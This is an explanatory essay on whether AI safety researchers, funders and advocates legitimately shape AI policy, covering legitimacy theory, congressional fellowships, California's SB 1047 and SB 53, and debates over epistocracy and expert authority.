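# Expert influence over AI policy and its democratic legitimacy

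## What makes influence over AI policy legitimate?

In the 2020s, legislatures began to write laws for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Some of the ideas and wording in those laws came from a fairly small circle of researchers, funders and advocates who think such systems could one day cause a catastrophe. No electorate had asked them to contribute. Whether they should have this influence is a question about legitimacy, the rightfulness of exercising power over others. Political theorists have long argued over similar questions about central banks, regulators and the European Union.

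In a simple hypothetical case, a researcher at a non-profit institute studies how advanced AI might go badly wrong. A foundation whose donor shares her worry pays her salary. A state senator wants to introduce a bill on frontier AI, but nobody on his staff understands how developers build these systems, so he asks her for help. She writes the definition of which systems the bill covers, the tests that developers must run before release, and the penalties for skipping them. The senator changes a few things and introduces the bill under his own name. The legislature passes it, the governor signs it, and companies must obey the law, much of which she wrote.

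California came close to this in 2024, when the legislature passed Senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047 but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have placed safety duties on the developers of the most powerful models. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, lists three co-sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. In California, co-sponsors are outside groups that promote a bill and often help to write it. Accounts differ on how much these three wrote. *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a supporter's account on Astral Codex Ten, credits them with much of the bill's "specifics and support". According to a hostile account in Pirate Wires, *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, the Center for AI Safety had received nearly $10 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy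 and drafted the bill "in all but name".

People might object to the researcher's part in the imagined bill for several reasons. A voter might object that nobody elected her, a small software company that it didn't see the text until it was finished, and a scientist from a rival school that the senator heard only one view of the danger. Somebody else will object to the donor's involvement. An engineer may think the tests are useless, which is a different kind of complaint. Her defenders can reply to most of these objections that the senator was elected and could have rejected her draft, and that legislators have always taken help from people who know more than they do.

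### Rightful, accepted, lawful, correct

Legitimacy matters most to people who dislike a rule. In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf (1998) wrote that an argument for the legitimacy of a government's decisions must establish "a moral duty to obey" them, even for people who would prefer a different decision. Without such an argument, a company that thinks the testing rule is foolish has no reason to comply beyond avoiding the fine.

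In *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, Scharpf (2003) argues that a policy needs more justification the more important the interests and convictions it may violate. He uses this to explain why hardly anyone questioned the legitimacy of European institutions for decades, when few people thought European policies affected anything they cared about much. By the same reasoning, a bill that requires AI developers to file a yearly report needs less justification than one that forbids them to build their next system.

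Perceived legitimacy is the degree to which people accept a power or rule as rightful, which surveys can measure. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) uses "legitimacy" alone to mean this belief among the people who live under a power, as many sociologists do. Scharpf uses both senses, writing of a moral duty in 1998 and of shared beliefs that secure compliance in 2003. A rule can have either kind of legitimacy without the other. People may accept the senator's bill only because they never learned who wrote it, or reject a properly made one after a well-funded campaign of scare stories.

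Legality is a narrower matter than legitimacy. The imagined case need not involve breaking any law, since foundations may pay researchers and senators may accept drafts from anyone. If the researcher had forgotten to file a form required of lobbyists, she would have broken the law, but few people would say that this alone made the bill an abuse of power. A process can also follow every disclosure rule and still give one group far more influence than it should have.

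Being right is also different from having legitimate influence. If the tests catch a dangerous system before release, the bill was a good one, but people could still ask what entitled this researcher and this donor to so much influence over it. Abiri makes a parallel point about AI systems themselves, arguing that whether a system pursues the right objectives is a separate question from who has the right to set them. His main evidence is social media, where companies gave people far wider means to speak and organise but still faced a crisis of legitimacy over who had put them in charge. This is evidence about what publics accept, so it bears primarily on perceived legitimacy. The logical distinction doesn't depend on that evidence, and it also applies in reverse, since an elected legislature can legitimately pass a foolish law.

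### Deciding, advising, lobbying and setting the agenda

Even if legitimacy concerns power over others, the researcher's conduct can raise questions of legitimacy. Only the legislature and the governor can bind anyone, but influence comes in degrees, and some of it leaves the official decision-maker little to decide. It helps to separate four activities.

Deciding means making a rule binding, and it requires the most authorisation, through either election or delegation by elected officials. Experts in democracies do sometimes decide, as when central banks and regulatory agencies make real policy choices. But as Scharpf pointed out in 2003, legislation sets these institutions' purposes and means, and an ordinary law can reverse their choices or end their independence if they stay in conflict with what political majorities strongly want.

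An adviser offers knowledge or a recommendation to someone who remains free to ignore it. An invitation therefore provides most of the authorisation an adviser needs, though advisers must also be honest about what they know and who pays them. According to a California State Senate press release, Governor Newsom convened a working group on frontier models after the veto of SB 1047 and gave it a task. Such a group has standing to answer the question it was given, but no special standing beyond that.

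Lobbying is pressing a decision-maker for an outcome one wants. In a democracy this requires no authorisation, since anybody may petition a legislator, and requiring a mandate would silence nearly everyone. But inequality between lobbyists does need justifying. If one side can pay for ten full-time staff in the state capital and the other cannot pay for one, the equal right to lobby is worth little to the second. The usual demands on lobbyists therefore concern disclosure and balanced access.

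Agenda-setting happens earliest, before there is a bill, and influences which problems officials notice and which remedies occur to them. Astral Codex Ten cites a report in *The New York Times* that Wiener got the idea for SB 1047 after attending "A.I. salons" in San Francisco, where young researchers, entrepreneurs, activists and amateur philosophers discussed the technology's future. Nobody could sensibly require a licence for such conversations. Novelists and newspapers set agendas too, and the only reasonable condition seems to be that others can compete for the same attention. But agenda-setting is the hardest of the four to hold to account, because there is no meeting or vote at which anyone could have objected.

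People need more authorisation the more directly their choices bind others and the harder those choices are to refuse or undo. The researcher is hard to classify because she has several of these roles at once. She is an adviser, since the senator invited her, but she is also something of a lobbyist, since she and the foundation both want the bill to pass. She also drafts the bill. If she sets the amount of computing power above which the law covers a system, and nobody in the legislature can tell whether the figure is sensible, then she has in effect decided it, even though the members vote on it.

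At that point the word "technocracy" begins to fit, meaning rule or decisive influence by people who owe their position to technical knowledge. Whether her influence is decisive is a factual question, and a useful test is what would have happened if the senator had disagreed with her. If he could have found another expert, understood the disagreement and changed the text, she was advising him. If he could only have accepted her draft or dropped the subject, her influence was decisive.

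### Input, output and throughput

Theorists of democracy commonly judge a rule's legitimacy by where it comes from and what it does. Scharpf first drew this distinction in 1970 and developed it in *Governing in Europe* (1999), a book on the European Union. Rules have input legitimacy when they respond to the expressed will of the people who must live under them, mainly through elections, and output legitimacy when they solve those people's shared problems. Scharpf tied the pair to Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government "by the people" and "for the people". Input legitimacy gives people a reason to obey because the laws are their own and no outside will has imposed them. Output legitimacy does so because an effective government gives a community more control over its fate than its members would have by acting separately or through the market.

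For Scharpf, output legitimacy comes from solving common problems of the governed. It also requires, among other things, courts, individual rights and checks on power that keep officials and special interests from using government for themselves. An expert who solves a problem that only she and her donor have would gain no output legitimacy. A government can also lose legitimacy by failing to act. *Governing in Europe* argues that economic integration weakened national governments' ability to solve problems, and with it their democratic legitimacy, and that European institutions did not fully make up the loss. If that is right, a government that cannot deal with a serious danger from AI has a legitimacy problem too, even if it follows the polls faithfully.

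Scharpf wrote in 2003 that within national democracies, neither input legitimacy nor output legitimacy could fully replace the other. In a later German essay, he said that on reflection he would give output priority, although some colleagues thought that even ranking the two equally falsified the democratic principle. Whether more of one can make up for a lack of the other remains in dispute, and much of the argument about AI experts depends on the answer.

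In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, the political scientist Vivien Schmidt (2013) added throughput legitimacy to the existing criteria of input and output legitimacy. It comes from the quality of the process that turns demands into rules, which includes efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness to consultation. Schmidt distinguishes transparency from accountability, which requires published documents but also somebody in particular who is in a position to scrutinise the people responsible. She also argues that throughput works differently from the other two criteria. A corrupt or biased process discredits even a policy that works and that people wanted, but a good process does not rescue a policy that fails or that hardly anyone had a say in. Much of this is a claim about how the public reacts, and her article is a work of theory illustrated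 with European cases, so it is best read as a plausible conjecture about American AI bills.

The imagined bill only passably meets the input criterion. Voters chose the senator and the members who voted with him, and can remove them, but the bill's content did not start with the voters. The bill probably lacked a mandate, meaning the authority to pursue a particular policy that somebody claims on the ground that the public has endorsed it. The senator may have won his seat on housing and bus fares. But holding office gives legislators the authority to pass laws without a mandate, and most of what any legislature passes was never put to the voters. A stronger objection is that the person who supplied the bill's content had neither a mandate nor an office.

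Output legitimacy is harder to judge. The bill has it if it reduces a danger that the people of the state really share, but nobody can show at the time of the vote that it will.

Throughput is the part an outsider can check. An outsider can find out whether the senator disclosed who wrote the draft and who pays that person, and whether companies, other academics and people with different worries about AI were heard while the text could still change. For SB 1047, some of this is on record. The co-sponsors were public, and Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* describes changes that Wiener made after talks with industry, academics and open-source developers. However, Calvin was counsel to one of the co-sponsors, and commenting on a draft gives people less influence than writing it.

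He also showed how readily advocates appeal to all three criteria at once. In a California State Senate press release on the floor vote, he said that Californians would be safer with the bill (an output claim), that the "vast majority" of them supported it (an input claim) and that it reflected months of engagement with interested parties (a throughput claim). Each claim needs its own evidence. A poll, for instance, cannot show that a safety test works.

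### The AI safety community and its missing mandate

The researcher in the case belongs to what people usually call the AI safety community: the researchers, funders and advocates whose main concern is severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI. The Center for AI Safety is a clear example. The community is informal, so it has no membership list and nobody can speak for all of it. Some members work at companies that build frontier AI. People concerned mainly with jobs, privacy or discrimination are not part of it, even when they support the same bill, as labour organisations did with SB 1047.

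One question is whether experts can legitimately influence AI policy without a democratic mandate. They may know more than the officials they help, and they may be right about the dangers of AI. These facts may matter, but they don't obviously entitle experts to a larger say than other citizens have.

The other question is whether experts who organise letters, protests and votes gain the mandate they lack or amplify a motivated minority. Schmidt counts interest-group pressure, letter-writing campaigns and demonstrations aimed at elected representatives as input, but the consultation of organised interests within rulemaking as throughput. The researcher could therefore leave the senator's office, start a letter-writing campaign for the same clauses and appear to have moved from expert drafting to public input. Ten thousand letters would show that ten thousand people cared enough to send one.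 The senator would have to find out in some other way what the rest of his constituents want and whether they would mind if he did as the letters ask.

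## How have AI safety experts influenced AI policy?

Members of the AI safety community have reached policymakers by several routes. Foundations have paid the salaries of staff in government offices and funded research at think tanks. Advocates have helped write bills, and researchers have sat on official panels and taken jobs in new government institutes. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, and it is much stronger on who had access to officials than on what officials did differently as a result.

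### Fellows in government offices

Congress has little technical expertise of its own. For 23 years it had an Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote about 750 reports under a politically balanced board of legislators. Congress abolished the office in the 1990s. According to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* (2026), lobbyists, companies and outside groups now provide technical advice in its place.

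One such group is the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that pays people with technical backgrounds to work in Washington. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, described the programme in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows train part-time for about ten weeks, then talk to congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks that might host them. If a fellow and a host choose each other, Horizon funds the fellow for a year or two. The base salary in 2023 was usually $105,000. The foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, incubated the programme and gave it almost $3 million for its 2022 class. Open Philanthropy had long funded work on catastrophic AI risk, and most of its money came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

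Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* made the scheme widely known in October 2023. It documented more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who led on AI legislation for the Senate majority leader, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed requiring companies to get a licence to work on advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Others worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the Department of Defense.

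Politico had less evidence about what the fellows did once they arrived. It said they appeared to be helping to write AI bills, based partly on an Open Philanthropy web page that said fellows would draft legislation and on photographs of two fellows at a private Senate forum on AI. It identified no clause that a fellow had written and no senator whose mind a fellow had changed. Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior aides, and Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan. This is good evidence that the fellows had access, but it falls well short of showing that a network "took over Washington".

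The critics in the article made two further charges. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that the fellows' funders would draw lawmakers' attention away from bias, misinformation and privacy, and that licensing would protect the largest companies from competition. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, saw a conflict of interest, because Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million. Open Philanthropy replied that the OpenAI money was a grant for safety work and bought no shares. Moskovitz said he would put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy. These replies partly address the suspicion that the donors wanted to make money. They do not address Stretton's broader objection that fellows should not work on any issue where their funder has a policy interest, because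 a donor who wants no profit may still want particular laws.

Zwetsloot replied that Horizon takes no policy positions, doesn't screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk, lets fellows and hosts choose the work, and refuses money from donors who seem to want specific outcomes. But Politico found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 saying that the programme would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also welcomed ideological diversity and required no particular worldview. Some fellows have published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* (2025). Still, a funder can influence an office without giving instructions, because an office that receives a free expert on biosecurity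 will probably do more about biosecurity, whatever that expert believes.

Later accounts were less careful than Politico's. Within days, Sage Lazzaro (2023) wrote in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence". The placements themselves were hardly covert, since Politico had found several on Horizon's own website. The former congressman David Skaggs objected more precisely that paying fellows through a separate institute made their ties to the original donor harder to see.

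### Other funders do the same

Non-profits commonly pay people to work temporarily for the US government, as the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows. In 2022 the Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt's Expanding Influence Apparatus* described at least 24 fellows whom the Federation of American Scientists had placed in federal posts under the Act. Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was a main funder of the scheme through his organisation Schmidt Futures, which could not sponsor such fellows directly because it was not registered as a non-profit. Schmidt Futures replied that it was only one of 20 contributors.

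Schmidt had large investments in AI and other technologies that the fellows' agencies dealt with, and the general counsel of the White House science office filed a whistleblower complaint over possible conflicts of interest. His financial stake looks more direct than Moskovitz's. But the evidence is similarly incomplete, because the Tech Transparency Project mostly showed that fellows' postings overlapped with Schmidt's investments, not that any fellow had influenced a decision in his favour.

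TechCongress, founded by a former House staffer, has a longer record than Horizon. Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026) reported 140 TechCongress placements in Congress. One fellow helped write a report on competition in digital markets, and another helped draft proposals to renew a research programme for small businesses. The American Association for the Advancement of Science also funds fellows in Congress, as Horizon and Open Philanthropy pointed out in their defence. Outside funding for staff who work on legislation is therefore an established practice, and it is unfair to treat Horizon as a unique intrusion, although this doesn't settle whether the practice is good. Horizon is harder to defend than some programmes because its first funder had strong views about the laws its fellows might work on.

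Horizon's programme continued despite the publicity. By 2025 it had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, by the Washington Examiner's count. In July 2026 it was recruiting for 2027 and claimed more than 100 fellows and alumni, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). It had also begun working with the Foundation for American Innovation, which trains conservative staff in AI policy, on a joint event that Harvard's *AI Innovation Security Policy Workshop* (2026) advertised to students. Offices that distrust Horizon have alternatives, such as the R Street Institute's *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy*, which offers congressional staff six weeks of teaching through a "market-oriented lens".

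There is now slightly better evidence of what Horizon's fellows work on. In a profile of a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Horizon credited her with work "supporting export controls" on advanced chips, a policy that many people worried about AI risk favour. The Washington Examiner reported this and said she received an offer to stay on in government. But national security hawks want the same controls, and the committee may have wanted them before she arrived.

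Horizon's funding is harder to trace. Good Ventures, another organisation that Moskovitz and Tuna run, gave it $11.8 million in 2023. The largest 2024 grants in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a list compiled from tax filings, are $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both manage donor-advised funds, and the filings do not have to name the donors whose money these funds pass on. The public, including voters whose senator has a Horizon fellow, therefore cannot tell from these grants how much Horizon still depends on its first patron.

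### Think tanks and government institutes

Open Philanthropy spent far more on research than on fellows. According to Politico, it gave Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology $97 million in two grants, and gave the RAND Corporation $15.5 million in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. Both think tanks said funders did not control their conclusions.

The clearest example of researchers trying to influence legislation comes from RAND. In April 2023, Jeff Alstott, a scientist there, emailed colleagues at another policy network a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staffers of both parties. He wrote that it was not a RAND report and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said this was because the text was not final. Congressional staff often see unfinished proposals and were free to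 ignore this one, but people who would have opposed the plan had no chance to respond because they hadn't seen it.

The framework that Blumenthal proposed with Senator Josh Hawley included licensing, though nobody has shown that Alstott's plan was the reason. Congress did not enact it, and there was no federal licensing law by September 2026, after the experts and their funders had had three years of access to congressional offices. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026) reported that a bipartisan group of representatives was still urging House leaders to act that month.

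AI safety experts may have had more success with the White House. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed" new export controls and an executive action due the following week, according to the Washington Examiner. President Biden signed an executive order on AI at the end of that month. Chief executives have reason to tell their staff that their work matters, and "informed" could mean a good deal or very little. If the claim is right, this route bypassed Congress, since an elected president made the decision and no member of Congress had to defend the text or vote on it.

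The main example of experts joining a new government body is Britain's AI Safety Institute, which launched in November 2023 and has since been renamed the AI Security Institute. Transformer notes that it has exemptions from civil service pay limits so that it can recruit technical talent. Politico asserted that researchers linked to effective altruism, a movement closely associated with concern about AI catastrophe, "largely dominate" British efforts to regulate advanced AI, but it gave no figures. Ministers choose to pay the institute's staff from public money and must answer to Parliament for the staff's work, which is an important difference from a privately funded fellowship.

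### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's frontier AI bills provide a fuller record, because committees published analyses and the legislature voted. Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Some evidence suggests that he sought help with the bill, however much of its text his co-sponsors wrote. The Center for AI Safety's counsel, quoted in Pirate Wires, said the centre set up its lobbying arm after many inquiries from policymakers, including Wiener. One part of the bill, a public computing cluster called CalCompute, came from Economic Security California Action, which Astral Codex Ten describes as an ordinary progressive group outside the AI safety community. In an open letter that May, Wiener (2024) said he had personally rejected various policy proposals.

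Legislators changed the text too. The California Senate Judiciary Committee worked out a new definition of artificial intelligence with Wiener and other interested parties, combining federal and international wording. In giving reasons to legislate, the committee's members quoted the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause in training the largest systems, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction, and a report by Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security. Open Philanthropy, which funded the Center for AI Safety, had also funded Scharre's work, according to Politico. People in one network had therefore supplied parts of the bill and some of the published arguments for it.

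But the committee also cited federal guidance on managing AI risks and the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which covers issues such as discrimination and privacy. One of the blueprint's authors, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, was among the sharpest critics of Open Philanthropy in Politico's article. The committee noted that in 2018 the legislature had endorsed the Asilomar Principles, which describe AI's risks as potentially catastrophic or existential. Elected members had therefore accepted the general concern years before Wiener's bill, although the principles came from a meeting of researchers and other scholars.

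The Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024. In August, Wiener removed a proposed state regulator for AI models and replaced a criminal penalty for lying to the government with a civil one, changes that Fortune (2024) linked to objections from the AI industry. Both houses then passed the amended bill by about three to one. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it singled out models by their size, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. Legislators did not override the veto by the deadline at the end of November.

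Experts also helped defeat the bill, and experts with a stake in the outcome advised both sides. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote against the bill, and members of Congress who opposed it cited her. In an article that Astral Codex Ten quotes, supporters complained that nobody mentioned her AI company or its backing from Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that campaigned against the bill.

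Newsom then appointed Li to the working group he convened on frontier AI. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* pointed out that the group's recommendations mostly mirrored the policies he had just vetoed, though they barely addressed companies' liability for catastrophic harm. Wiener built his next bill, SB 53, on those recommendations. The bill required large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, and it protected whistleblowers. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) lists its sources as Economic Security California Action, Encode (formerly Encode Justice) and the Secure AI Project, and no longer includes the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm.

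The sponsors did not get everything they wanted this time either. In September 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed late amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and made some risk assessments confidential. Anthropic supported the bill, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it. The Senate passed an earlier version unanimously, and the Assembly then approved the bill 45 to 7. Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

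In New York, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it to more closely match California's law. The compromise that California politicians had reached thus limited what New York politicians could enact. Illinois legislators have since introduced a bill on the same subject, Senate Bill 315.

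### What a legislature's vote authorises

Defenders of the experts can use this history to argue that elected officials stayed in charge. SB 53 binds companies because elected legislators passed it and an elected governor signed it. These officials also rejected parts of the first bill, and the final law dropped liability, the new regulator and most of the original penalty. If experts are advisers when a politician can overrule them, the sponsors were advisers, since Newsom rejected their bill and appointed other people to advise him.

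Critics can reply that legislators vote only on the options that reach them. The commentator Norman Lewis, in *The public has been shut out of the AI debate*, argued after Britain's 2023 AI summit that officials had fixed the "frame of reference" for regulation before consulting the public. He thought ordinary people would have put more weight on lost jobs, false information and errors in facial recognition. He offered no evidence for this, but his point about timing doesn't depend on it. Californians never voted on whether catastrophic risk should be the AI problem that Wiener took up.

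The working group's report can support either side. The panel included a leading opponent of SB 1047 but recommended similar policies. It may have done so because those policies were sensible, or because its members mainly considered remedies that SB 1047 had already made familiar. The published record doesn't show which explanation is right, and both may be partly true. The same doubt applies to independent audits, which SB 1047 would have required from 2026. In September 2026, Newsom signed two bills that set out a framework for these audits.

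The more serious complaint about agendas is that attention to catastrophe leaves no room for other concerns about AI. Venkatasubramanian told Politico that Congress might give AI "one shot" before losing interest. This was a reasonable fear in 2023, but it applies poorly to the states. Transformer counted 1,346 AI bills across 48 states in 2026, and Newsom signed a law against deepfakes in the same season that he vetoed SB 1047. People with other worries about AI could evidently get bills introduced and passed. The fear is harder to dismiss in Congress, where far fewer bills become law.

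The votes seem enough to rebut the charge that unelected experts made California's law. But they don't justify the unequal chance to influence officials before a bill exists, which depends heavily on who can pay for research and staff. A legislature could reduce that inequality by employing more experts. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, asks in Transformer why Congress relies on private money for expertise when it could hire people. One of his former co-authors estimates that a new Office of Technology Assessment would cost nearly $100 million a year, roughly what Open Philanthropy gave the Georgetown centre in two grants. Zwetsloot also says he would like Congress to have permanent experts so that it doesn't need fellowships like his. According to Kosar, few politicians will argue for the money, because voters tend to think Congress already has too many staff.

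## Does expertise entitle anyone to shape the rules?

If legislatures hired their own AI experts, they would depend less on private donors, but those experts would still have more influence over the rules than other citizens. That influence needs a justification, and the boldest one is that people who know more about politics should have more power over it. A system that works this way is called an epistocracy. The experts who advised politicians in California and Washington did not ask for anything so drastic, but the argument for epistocracy is the clearest version of a view many people find natural, that those who know better should decide.

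### The case for rule by the knowledgeable

In the *Republic*, Plato compared a city to a ship whose owner is strong but rather deaf and short-sighted. The sailors fight over the helm, although none of them has learned navigation, and they dismiss the one man who understands it as a useless stargazer. Plato concluded that philosophers should rule, because he thought they knew both what a city should aim at and how to get there. Most defenders of experts today would not claim that experts know both.

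Jason Brennan, a philosopher at Georgetown University, gave a more modest version in *Against Democracy* (2016). He starts from juries. If jurors ignore the evidence and convict a man because they dislike his looks, they wrong him even if he happens to be guilty. Brennan thinks that voters hold a similar power over one another, and he argues roughly as follows:

1. Nobody may impose high-stakes decisions on people unless a competent body makes those decisions competently and in good faith.
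2. Electorates in which every adult has an equal vote often decide important matters incompetently. Most voters know little about politics and have little reason to learn, since one vote hardly ever changes a result.
3. Some form of epistocracy would probably decide more competently.
4. So, if it really would, epistocracy is more just than democracy.

One form he considers would give extra votes to people who pass a test of basic political knowledge. Another would let a council of knowledgeable people veto laws but not make them. He recommends trying such schemes on a small scale first, which is sensible because the evidence for the third premise is much weaker than the evidence that voters are ill-informed.

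Even if Brennan is right, his argument gives little support to the researcher who drafted the senator's bill. He claims only that incompetence takes away a right to rule, not that knowledge gives anyone that right. His argument might show that legislators who cannot understand an AI bill shouldn't pass it, but not that she may write it for them. She would have to be competent too. She may know a great deal about how AI models misbehave but very little about liability law or the finances of small software companies, and a competent decision about the bill requires knowledge of all three.

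### "What makes you boss?"

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the Brown University philosopher David Estlund agrees with Plato that political questions have better and worse answers, and that some people know those answers better than others. But he denies that this knowledge gives them authority. He calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy, and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" For example, a doctor may know that her patient should stop drinking, but that doesn't entitle her to force him to.

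His argument against epistocracy has two premises:

1. Nobody has legitimate authority over others unless there is a justification for it that every qualified point of view could accept.
2. Any proposal to give a particular group more power depends on a claim that its members know better, and some qualified point of view could reject that claim.
3. So a group's superior knowledge, even where it is real, does not give it authority.

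By "qualified" Estlund means roughly that a point of view is neither mad nor vicious. This rules out a racist's objection to sharing power, but not the objection of a decent person who reasons carefully. Such a person might worry that well-educated people share unidentified biases, and that giving them extra votes would do more harm than their education could offset. Equal voting avoids this problem because it doesn't require ranking citizens by wisdom. Estlund holds that democratic procedures must also do better than chance at reaching good decisions.

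Much depends on which points of view qualify. If the test is strict, perhaps only people who would accept rule by experts pass it. A lax test lets somebody object to any arrangement, including majority rule, and Brennan has argued that a reasonable person could well object to being governed by an ignorant majority. Estlund can reply that political equality is the starting point and only departures from it need such justification. Epistocrats deny this, and that is the basic disagreement between the two sides.

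The AI case doesn't depend on settling who counts as qualified. The people who reject the AI safety community's view of which dangers matter most include many other AI researchers, who would qualify under any plausible test. Still, Estlund's argument is about commands, so it isn't an objection to advice that the senator can judge for himself.

### Citizens choose the ends, experts the means

In *The Rule of the Many* (1996), the philosopher Thomas Christiano argued that citizens should choose their society's aims, including how to trade one off against another, while politicians, officials and experts work out how to achieve them. Citizens need an equal say over aims because aims determine whose interests count and for how much. Achieving those aims takes specialised knowledge that most people have no time to acquire. Christiano concluded that experts' greater influence over how aims are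 achieved does not make them rulers, as long as they faithfully serve the aims citizens have chosen.

It is hard to know whether the experts are faithful. In *Rational Deliberation among Experts and Citizens* (2012), Christiano suggested that people can check expertise through a chain of partial understanding, in which nobody has to understand everything. Specialists criticise one another, people in neighbouring fields understand enough to notice bad work, and political staff understand enough to question those people. Without such a chain, citizens are left with what the philosopher Cristina Lafont calls blind deference. In the imagined case, the chain is broken because nobody in the senator's office understands AI. A privately funded fellow could repair it, but the office would then rely on the fellow's funder for its ability to check experts whom the same funder may also pay.

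Some writers would let experts decide more than the means. Lucile Ter-Minassian's *Democratizing AI Governance* (2025) sets out the case for expert leadership before arguing for a mixture of expert and public control. On this view, scientists establish what is true by testing it, and a majority vote cannot change the result. She gives the example of the COVID-19 pandemic, when she says epidemiological expertise necessarily took precedence over public opinion about lockdowns. But the example supports Christiano better than it supports rule by experts. Epidemiologists could estimate how many infections a lockdown would prevent, but their expertise could not settle whether preventing them was worth months of closed schools. In most democracies, ministers decided that.

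The pandemic also shows why the two jobs are hard to separate. "Lock down now" includes a judgement about schools, even though it sounds like technical advice. Advice about AI often mixes the two in the same way. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Somebody had to choose the number 50, because it can't be derived from facts about AI. Somebody also had to choose the limit to a single incident, which excludes harms that reach millions of people gradually, such as the loss of jobs.

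Experts also make value judgements, less visibly, when they decide how much evidence is enough. The philosopher Richard Rudner pointed out in 1953 that how sure a scientist should be before accepting a hypothesis depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Suppose a laboratory tests whether a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. If the testers set a low threshold for alarm, they will sometimes delay a harmless and useful product, but if they set a high one, they may release a dangerous model. Whoever picks the threshold is weighing these two mistakes against each other, even if the choice is presented as a technical detail.

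*From Technocracy to Democracy* (2026), by the legal scholar Mehmet Bilal Unver, finds the same thing on a large scale in the European Union's AI Act of 2024. The Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to manage risks and provide human oversight, but European standards bodies write much of the detail, and a company that follows their standards is legally presumed to have complied. According to Unver, experts therefore largely settle what level of risk is acceptable and how to trade off different ideas of fairness, in forums that industry and technical specialists dominate. Elected politicians chose this arrangement, as they do when they delegate to independent agencies, but they handed over some decisions about what the rules should achieve as well as how to achieve it.

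### One risk and two reasonable answers

A simplified case shows what experts cannot settle. Suppose an AI system designs new medicines that save 3,000 lives a year. The system also carries a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a disaster that would kill a million people. Anna and Tom both accept these figures.

Anna would allow the system because a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of a million deaths comes to 1,000 expected deaths a year, and the medicines save three times as many people. Tom would forbid it. The chance of at least one disaster over 30 years is about 3 per cent, and he thinks a million deaths at once would damage institutions and survivors in ways that the same number of scattered deaths would not. He also objects that many of the people at risk will never need the medicines and never agreed to the gamble. Anna replies that nobody asked the patients either, and that they will certainly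 die if the system is forbidden.

Experts could still help Anna and Tom. Engineers might reduce the risk, or doctors might show that a weaker, safer system would find most of the same medicines, and either could end the argument in practice. But if the figures stay as they are, no further fact will show that Anna or Tom is mistaken. Tom's view is compatible with standard decision theory, which requires him to weigh outcomes consistently by his own scale of value. On that scale, a million deaths at once may be more than a thousand times as bad as a thousand deaths. Moral philosophers could help both of them see what their views imply, but philosophers disagree about such cases too.

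Before a heavy-ion collider opened in New York in 2000, scientists calculated upper limits on the chance that its experiments would destroy the Earth. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, a response from that year, argues that a risk as high as one of these limits would be unacceptable even given the benefits of the research. It concedes that stricter criteria might delay or rule out some interesting experiments, but rejects the attitude that every interesting experiment must go ahead. Physicists are the right people to calculate the chance, but their training doesn't teach them how much risk to everyone else a discovery is worth, and they have an obvious interest in the answer.

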